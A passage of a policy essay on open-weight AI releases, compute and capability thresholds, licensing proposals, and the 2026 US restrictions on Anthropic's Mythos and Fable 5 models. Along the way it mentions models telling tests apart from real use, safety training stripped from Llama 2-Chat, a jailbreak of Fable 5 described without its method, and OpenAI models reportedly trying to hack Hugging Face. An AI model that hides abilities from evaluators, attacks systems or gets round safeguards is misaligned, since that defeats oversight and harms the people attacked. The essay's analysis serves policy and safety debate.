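Kimi K3 was nevertheless much more dangerous than gpt-oss. The institutes judged that it could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if someone gave it a way in. They tested it on a simulated network with no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to attack.

By December, Moonshot had largely caught up with the closed models of the summer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model and one that Anthropic released in June performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger security, although neither completed the hardest. AISI had put the lag behind closed models at six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag had shortened by July 2026, and these results suggest that it has stayed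 about the same since. AISI treats the lag as warning time before an ability becomes available without the protections of a closed service.

These results make the 2024 assessment of automated hacking out of date. An open release now gives attackers the abilities of a recent frontier model and, unlike with a closed model, nobody can monitor their use or refuse their requests. Each release still adds only a modest amount over the previous open model. Neither comparison shows how many attacks have resulted.

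The recent evidence on biology is more indirect. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 as High in biology. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level, though Gemini 3 Pro had reached an early-warning level.

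OpenAI first treated a product as having High capability in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, and it did so as a precaution. In CAISI's tests of overall ability, the open model GLM-5.2 equalled GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. If GLM-5.2 is as strong in biology as in other areas, the best open models have probably passed the point at which OpenAI began to take special precautions. But general ability is an imperfect guide to ability in biology, especially if a developer has filtered the training data. The most direct way to find out would be to repeat the worst-case tests of gpt-oss on the leading open models of late 2026.

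### What open weights make possible

Some safety research requires access to the weights. To study how a model reaches its answers, researchers have to examine its internal calculations, which a normal paid service doesn't reveal. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. *Deep Ignorance* used an open Meta model to compile its list of suspicious terms, and published its own models so that others could test them.

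Open weights also save researchers the cost of training a model, which Kapoor and colleagues estimate at about $6 million for Meta's Llama 2 models at early 2024 prices. A downloaded model stays the same, so other scientists can repeat an experiment years later. Developers of closed models regularly retire old ones, which has made some published results impossible to reproduce.

Outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open model and attack it with the same tools a criminal would use. But they can't do a complete audit without the training data, which they need to trace where a bias came from or check whether the model was trained on the questions in a test.

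Private use matters most to organisations with confidential records, such as hospitals and banks. Security teams can also run an open model privately and adapt it to their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for open models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off.

Most of the evidence for these benefits is examples like this one, and nobody has totaled the benefits in a way that allows comparison with the risks. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't weigh benefits against dangers or account for the downsides of withholding a model.

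A fair comparison would also apply the marginal test to the benefits. Older open models already support much of the research, and the controlled access that Shevlane proposed could support more. Publishing the strongest model therefore adds only part of the total value of open models. It adds most for researchers who need to study current abilities and users who can't send their data to anyone else.

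### Attack and defence in software

The main argument for wide access is that defenders can find software flaws before attackers do. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws and reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. AI could also help rewrite old, insecure programs. Tse and colleagues argue that open models let defenders respond faster and depend less on a few suppliers.

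Zhang doubts that this is enough. Defenders have to find every flaw, and they also need tools they can trust inside important systems, but AI still makes mistakes. An attacker can tolerate an unreliable tool because one success makes up for many failures. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term.

How much an attacker gains from repeated attempts depends on where they make them. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles. An attacker searching public code on a private computer could make that many attempts, and so could a defender. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the owner.

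Finding a software flaw protects people only after they install the fix. Open models lag behind closed ones, so defenders have several months to use the stronger tools first, if closed developers let them. Large companies with security teams can use that time, but small firms, schools and town councils often can't, and Kimi K3 could already attack poorly defended networks. Wide access therefore probably helps well-staffed organisations and exposes weaker ones, so its overall effect on software security is hard to judge.

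Because the largest models need expensive hardware, Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But OpenAI expects most catastrophic cyberattacks to come from advanced attackers, so the cost of hardware may do little to prevent the worst attacks.

### Attack and defence in biology

Early studies found little added danger. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which a language model didn't significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They also suggest that information may not be the main obstacle. The gpt-oss results support this in part, since every model did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

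Closed developers have become less confident since then. Their ratings of mid-2026 models show that they could no longer rule out meaningful help to a novice trying to build a weapon, though the ratings don't prove that a novice could succeed. Zhang notes that Anthropic also couldn't confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping a state with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction.

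AI can help defenders in biology too. Bengio and colleagues mention faster development of medicines, earlier detection of outbreaks and better containment. But most of this work takes place in laboratories, drug companies and public-health agencies, and a developer could give them access without publishing the weights. Millions of small organisations and volunteers, by contrast, have software to protect. Wide access therefore adds less to defence in biology than in software, and a mistake could do far more harm.

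That makes the case for withholding dangerous abilities stronger in biology than in software, even though recent direct evidence about open models is more limited in biology. If filtering works at larger scale, developers wouldn't have to withhold the whole model. They could publish one that contains little information about pathogens and is still useful to almost everyone. Researchers who need the missing information could get it from a controlled service.

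### Rare disasters, future tools and hidden misuse

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. If each of 100 releases carried a 1% chance of causing one, there would still be a 37% chance that none did. It is even weaker evidence that new releases are safe, because most past models were much less capable.

Tests before release have a similar limitation. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. A published model can also become more dangerous as people find better ways to train it, connect it to new tools or combine it with other models. Before releasing a model, its developer therefore has to judge what people will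 be able to do with it years later.

Misuse of open models is also harder to detect. Companies such as OpenAI publish reports on criminals they have caught using their services, but nobody keeps such records for models run on private computers. Investigators may find the victim of an attack without ever learning which model the attacker used. Counts of known cases will therefore overstate the danger of closed models relative to open ones.

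The evidence is weakest on whether publishing weights makes people more likely to lose control of AI. Tse and colleagues leave this danger out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, but they promise to revise the framework if such evidence appears. Some of them work for Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and so has an interest in the answer. Bengio argues that every additional holder of the weights adds some risk of losing control, but this argument remains largely untested.

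## At what capability would restriction begin, and what would a licence require?

A government that wanted to restrict only dangerous models would need a way to recognise them. It could consider how much computing power was used to train a model, what the model can do in tests, or how much danger its release would add beyond that posed by tools already available. Current law relies mainly on computing power, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

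### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers often estimate it as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would reach that total in about a month. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, set a threshold ten times higher, requiring developers to tell the government about models above 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure that September in SB 53, a law on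 safety disclosures. Llama 3.1 is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

Compute is the most practical trigger for a licence to develop a model, because developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, suggest using it only to set a minimum level of scrutiny. As algorithms improve, the same ability takes less compute to reach, so a model below the threshold could still be dangerous.

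### Where the EU's open-source exemption ends

The AI Act has lighter rules for developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. These developers don't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. They must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

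This exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any such risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer whose model reaches 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using evidence such as test results and the number of users.

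A duty to prevent theft of a model's weights is hard to reconcile with a plan to give them away. The Act's voluntary code of practice partly resolves this by waiving its security commitment for any model less capable than one that people can already download. Responsibility can also pass to another company after release, because, as Tse and colleagues explain, a company that significantly changes an open model's abilities or risks becomes the provider of the new version. Andrš (2026) writes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model private does not guarantee exemption from the rules either.

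The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### What a compute line misses

DeepSeek's R1 was close to the frontier in early 2025. DeepSeek built it on a model that uses about 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, training that model took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the European threshold.

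The higher American threshold, 10^26 operations, now misses many of the strongest closed models too. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so the figures come from the company that trained the models. They cover the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply to the post points out that Kaplan says only "most", so the strongest Claude models may have used more.

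Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 outside the rules, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

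Lowering the training-size threshold for restriction would cover more of the dangerous models, but also more harmless ones. As training gets cheaper, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and would eventually examine small firms and universities. McCandlish wants rules to be based on a model's abilities and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run.

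Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower loss means better predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that each laboratory adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss can reflect better algorithms as well as more compute, and Kaplan says it helps forecast how strong a model will be. But it doesn't capture the effects of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

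### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold describes an ability that would be too dangerous without stronger protections, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. The developer defines the threshold before testing the model. In one test described by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps.

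Capability evaluations measure danger far more directly than compute does. But Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, has argued that they are not on track to play the role policymakers expect. Safety commitments like the ones sixteen AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 depend on accurate tests.

Tests can easily underestimate a model's capabilities, because they reveal only those the testers managed to elicit. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open models to test modified versions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to repeat the tests after any important change to the model's training, tools or release. They also want lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because more people can misuse open models and nobody can monitor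 their use. Both measures make sense, but a regulator that adopted both could count the ease of removing safeguards twice.

Tests also go out of date quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) estimate that the length of the tasks models can complete, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. A test that separated weak models from strong ones when a legislature began debating it might no longer do so when the law took effect. The METR researchers also report that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

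Independent testers depend on the company for much of their evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to its research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence could check such conclusions itself, although the public would still have to trust the regulator.

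Companies also disagree about where the line should be. Özcan and colleagues contrast two models from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 with few restrictions, though R1 scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on some general tests. Those scores don't prove that R1 was as dangerous, because general ability and skill with weapons can differ, but no common rule required DeepSeek to check whether it was.

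### Marginal risk as a threshold

A regulator could compare each new model with those already available instead of setting a fixed capability threshold. Tse and colleagues use this comparison to decide how much checking an open model needs. A model stronger than the best closed models would get the most intensive evaluation, along with an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equalled them would get standard tests. One well below them would need only simplified tests and self-regulation by the industry.

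This spares small developers from proving the safety of models that change little. But as the most advanced models improve, a new model with Kimi K3's hacking skills would soon qualify for the lightest treatment, even if schools and small firms were no better protected. Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing the cumulative trend, which would help only if the reviewers were willing to tighten the rules for weaker models.

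Marginal risk is more useful for deciding whether a restriction would achieve anything, which a fixed capability threshold can't show.

### Tiered and staged release

Several recent proposals combine these measures and offer options besides publishing the weights or withholding them. Özcan and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers keep publishing most models but let only approved researchers download the riskiest ones. They compare this with UK Biobank, a collection of medical data that scientists must apply to use. Other researchers could work in a "sandbox", a controlled environment where they could experiment with a model without copying its weights.

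Toh and Jain divide models into three tiers. Anyone could download models meant for learning. Users might have to register and identify themselves to get models meant for research and development. Vetted organisations could use frontier models under supervision, but there would be no public downloads. A model's tier depends on its capability, autonomy, intended field and use, and safety record. If these point to different tiers, the highest one applies, so calling a frontier model a teaching aid wouldn't put it in the lowest tier. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers.

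The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, sorts models into three risk zones. A developer may publish a green model's weights if the model would remain acceptably safe even after someone maliciously modified it. A yellow model needs restrictions or a gradual release. A red model has crossed a line the developer treats as unacceptable, so the developer suspends its release. The zone also depends on how well society could cope with misuse. This criterion is hard to apply to published weights because they reach well-prepared and badly prepared countries at the same time.

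Z.ai, which helped write the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.ai then gave more people access through its service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders a head start, but the company itself decided when the model was ready.

Such a scheme could work as follows for an imagined model, Heron. Its developer trained it with 4 × 10^25 operations and hopes to publish the weights. That is above the European compute line, so the open-source exemption doesn't apply, but below the American line. The developer then asks four groups of novices to carry out the simulated steps of a biological attack. In this example, the yellow zone begins at a 20% success rate and the red zone at 40%. All these figures are invented.

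| Help available to the novices | Novices who succeed |
|---|---|
| The internet only | 10% |
| Heron with its safeguards | 12% |
| The best existing open model, with its safeguards removed and extra training in biology | 18% |
| Heron, modified in the same way | 25% |

The developer can offer Heron as a service because, at 12%, it is in the green zone. Publishing the weights would also give attackers the modified version, which at 25% is in the yellow zone. The developer therefore keeps the weights private, lets vetted biologists and security specialists study the model, and looks for ways to make it safer.

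The developer could retrain Heron without the most dangerous biology texts. If a modified version of the retrained model scored only 15%, the developer could publish the retrained model's weights. This would mean paying for most of the training twice, so filtering the data at the start would have been cheaper.

The choice of threshold changes the outcome. A compute line would treat the original and filtered versions alike, because both took about the same number of operations. If a competitor published a model that also scored 25%, a rule based purely on marginal risk would let the developer publish the original Heron, while the 20% line would still stop it. Under Toh and Jain's scheme, even the filtered version would probably stay off the internet if it could work for long periods with authority to act for its user, because high autonomy pushes a model towards the top tier whatever it knows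 about biology. Many of the best open models of 2026 can work as agents, so this scheme would restrict far more of them than the zones would.

The 25% result is also less certain than it looks in the table. With 100 novices in each group, its margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the true figure could be above or below the 20% line. A regulator would have to decide in advance whether to restrict a model when the result is this uncertain.

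### The licensing proposals of 2023

Licensing advanced AI attracted unusually wide support in 2023. That May, Sam Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and tests of whether a model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping its developer's control. He said the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects.

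In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper proposes safety standards, duties to register and report, and enforcement that could include licences to deploy the most capable models or even to train them. It argues that ordinary product regulation might be too slow because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in service, and models spread quickly through publication or theft. It also warns of regulatory capture.

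In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, given to the same subcommittee that Altman addressed, Bengio (2023) proposed that only licensed organisations and individuals should have access to the source code and trained models of systems "beyond a critical threshold of competency". He compared this with the rules for airline pilots and people with security clearances, who must show that they are skilled and trustworthy. To keep a few companies from gaining too much power, many licence holders would have to spread the benefits to the public.

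The testimony doesn't define the critical threshold. It recommends registering models above some amount of compute, without giving a number, and leaves the tests of competency to future regulators. That was reasonable in 2023, when such tests hardly existed, but it makes the proposal hard to assess, because the burden it would impose depends on how many models it would cover.

Some of the other measures were stricter than licensing. Bengio wanted highly advanced AI that might develop its own goals to face strict requirements or bans until there was clear evidence of safety, and gave reinforcement learning as an example. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train all the leading models, so a ban on the method would have stopped or transformed the development of most of them.

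In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal and Republican senator Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation that would have created an independent licensing body. Companies would have needed a licence to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have had to manage risks, test models before deployment, look after their data and report harmful incidents. The body could have audited licence holders, and its staff would have had to follow conflict-of-interest rules.

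Congress did not enact the framework. The executive order that followed in October required reports instead of licences. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for the largest models and a way to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it selected models by size and cost and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

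### What a licence would require

Most of these proposals would require a licence holder to test its models, protect the weights, report serious incidents and accept that the regulator could withdraw the licence.

Testing would start before training, with an estimate of what the model might be able to do. In his testimony, Bengio asks for documented safety analyses before training, before deployment and continuously afterwards, with independent audits. For an open model, the tests would have to include modified versions, and Tse and colleagues say auditors would need access to the model's weights and internal workings.

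Security requirements could rise with a model's abilities. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, described five levels of protection for weights, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. A company that has to keep its weights secret can't publish them, so a licensing law that allowed open models would need a separate permission to release weights, for models that had passed stricter tests.

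Incident reporting could follow the model of California's SB 53. As signed, the law gives developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers can only report incidents they notice, and they are much less likely to notice one when the model is running on somebody else's computer.

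Withdrawing a licence would stop a company from training or selling a closed model. The regulator could also order the company to destroy the weights. If the company had released the weights openly, the regulator could block future releases but could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

Governments already license other dangerous technologies in different ways. The details below for aircraft, medicines and nuclear power follow American practice.

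| | Aircraft | Medicines | Nuclear power | General-purpose AI with systemic risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission? | The design, the factory, each aircraft and each pilot | Trials in people, then sale for particular uses | Building and running a plant, and holding nuclear material | Neither training nor release |
| What is the main evidence? | Engineering analysis and flight tests | Controlled trials of benefits and side effects | Safety analysis, security plans and inspections | The developer's own tests, which the Commission can check |
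| Who must report problems? | Manufacturers, airlines and others | Manufacturers, within 15 days for serious unexpected side effects | Plant operators | Developers |
| What can the regulator withdraw? | Permission to fly | Approval for sale | Permission to operate | Access to the EU market |

The best comparison with another industry depends on when the danger arises. If people mainly fear misuse by customers, a developer could train a model freely and seek approval before releasing it, as drug companies do with medicines. If they fear that a spy could steal the weights, or that a model could escape during development, approval before release would come too late. The regulator would have to inspect the laboratory, as nuclear regulators inspect power plants. Bengio fears both kinds of danger and has called for more scrutiny than any of these industries receives.

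AI regulators would have weaker evidence than aviation or drug regulators have. Aircraft engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break and then test a real wing to check the answer, but nobody can calculate which abilities a model will have after training. Medicines are closer to AI, because researchers often can't predict their effects and have to run trials. But a drug regulator approves a medicine for particular conditions, while people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything.

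Medicines regulators also weigh harm against benefit, and approve drugs with severe side effects for patients who would otherwise die. Most of the AI thresholds are based only on how dangerous a model is, although Tse and colleagues tell developers to compare the added risk of openness with the added benefit. A regulator that ignored benefits would refuse some models whose publication would do more good than harm.

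Reviews of AI models would have to be much faster than those in industries such as pharmaceuticals. Testing a new drug in people usually takes years, but a frontier AI model may be out of date within months. A slow review would protect people from a dangerous model, but it could also keep hospitals and software security teams from using a better one.

Even a regulator with strong powers may hesitate to use them. American authorities grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 only after two crashes had killed 346 people and many other countries had grounded the plane. Businesses could depend on a leading AI model as heavily as airlines depend on an aircraft, and switching it off would disrupt them all at once. A licence could reduce this problem by setting out smaller steps the regulator could take, such as blocking new customers or disabling a single dangerous function.

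### What is law in December 2026

No licence of the kind proposed in 2023 exists in the European Union or the United States. The EU has adopted several of the proposed licence conditions as duties, covering tests, security and incident reports, with penalties for violations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar rules that take effect in January 2027.

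Congress has passed no general law that requires developers to get approval for frontier models, and the White House review remains voluntary. In June 2026, an export directive restricted access to some of the strongest models, but developers did not need a licence to build them.

China comes closer to requiring permission. Under its 2023 rules, companies must go through a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public. Özcan and colleagues note that the rules apply to open and closed models, but deal mainly with matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The rules do much less about the unexpected abilities of advanced systems.

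The EU's rules are the most demanding test so far of whether a government can supervise frontier models. The European Commission began enforcing them with an evaluation unit of 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had nearly 3,000 staff in recent years to oversee fewer than a hundred power reactors and the many other users of nuclear material. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement, although the European Commission said it would keep applying the rules. A full licensing system would give such a unit more work, since it would have to decide on every model above the threshold before the developer could go ahead.

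## What happened when access to the strongest models was restricted in 2026?

Access to some frontier models narrowed sharply in 2026, even without a licensing law. In April, Anthropic released a model that was exceptionally good at hacking only to organisations it had chosen. In June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, and both went offline for everyone. In November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models. These events are the closest thing yet to a test of restricted access, though they involve only one company and mainly the risk of cyberattacks.

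### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model's hacking skill came from its general coding ability, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find the flaws in it. Mythos had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, according to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's description of the programme it set up to share the model.

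Anthropic limited access to Mythos to eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Seven of the partners were large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom. The others were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The partners were to use the model for defensive security work, and Anthropic would share what it learned with the rest of the industry. All the organisations used the model through Anthropic or a cloud provider, so none received the weights. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It also promised to donate $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

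All the named partners were American. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, described businesses and governments elsewhere "begging for access". The Bank of England pressed Anthropic to admit British banks and announced that the banks would start to get Mythos within days. European regulators and executives said they still had no access and couldn't tell how many weaknesses Mythos had found. The White House budget office was preparing for federal departments to use a version of the model.

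Bengio told Nolan it made no sense that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else", and asked about all the companies and countries left without the model. He called for a regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, along with international agreements that include China. He did not object to restriction as such, having proposed in 2023 that only licensed organisations should hold the most capable models. In April 2026 there was a short list of holders, as he had wanted, but a company had decided who was on it.

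Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) praises Anthropic's caution but makes a similar complaint. A company with limited staff and money was choosing which infrastructure to defend first. It would miss things, and the people harmed by its mistakes would have had no say. Fifty companies also couldn't replace the expertise of the whole research community. Fortune (2026) reported that some security experts went further and argued that the world would be safer if every defender could use Mythos.

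Releasing the model to every defender in April would also have released it to attackers, because Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted to tell them apart. Admitting more defenders faster was a better alternative. Anthropic did some of this on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, all of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

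That brought the total to about 200 organisations. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Those without access still benefited when a partner fixed software they used, so it was sensible to start with the most widely used software. But a town council or small hospital with custom systems gained little, because no partner was likely to check those systems.

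The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes the broader criticism that government and industry spend heavily on keeping attackers away from models and too little on making computer systems harder to attack. What happened to the flaws Anthropic found partly supports this.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. One of the main changes was to how long the government would have with a new model. The draft allowed up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order set 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and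 Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of hacking ability.
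- The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

Many researchers prefer a capability threshold like this one to a limit on computing power, but outsiders can't see where it is set. The scheme would also have changed the procedure Anthropic used in April by having officials help pick the partners. Another part of the order directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

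The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. Officials still had their powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### The release of Fable 5

In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had gone from finding all existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so much of the work was presumably close to finished on 2 June, but outsiders had little means of judging what had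 changed in a week.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on the same day and are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless too, so a user who found a small gap in the filter would usually get an answer only to one of those.

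The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack these safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic warned that somebody would probably find one eventually.

### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the directive as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. The Associated Press called it the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*,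 ABC News, 2026).

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, although the directive didn't order it to cut off Americans. The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An address or credit card shows roughly where customers are, but not their citizenship. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality.

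The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, so most of what is publicly known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, the company being restricted.

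Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026). Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

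If those tests are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it had tested, and Amazon and the government had the original report and could have contradicted it. The tests don't rule out that someone could have extended the method to more dangerous tasks. Officials may have worried about that on 12 June, when they knew less than they did two weeks later.

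There was a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and a closed model can go offline within hours and come back later. If the method had turned out to be serious, waiting for a full investigation might have given attackers time to use it.

Nationality was a poor criterion for this risk. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and most foreign users had no interest in hacking. Export law is designed to keep technology from foreigners, and American rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. A law written for dangerous models could have let officials suspend the risky function or demand a better filter by a deadline, without taking Fable 5 away from people who used it for unrelated work.

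Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to the decision and the process. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

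The complaint about process is persuasive even if officials were right to be worried. Without written reasons, Anthropic had to guess what it needed to fix. Customers couldn't tell how long the suspension would last, and other developers couldn't tell which kinds of jailbreak would get their models recalled. The directive also came during a separate legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and it is hard to rule out improper motives when a decision is unexplained.

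### How the controls ended

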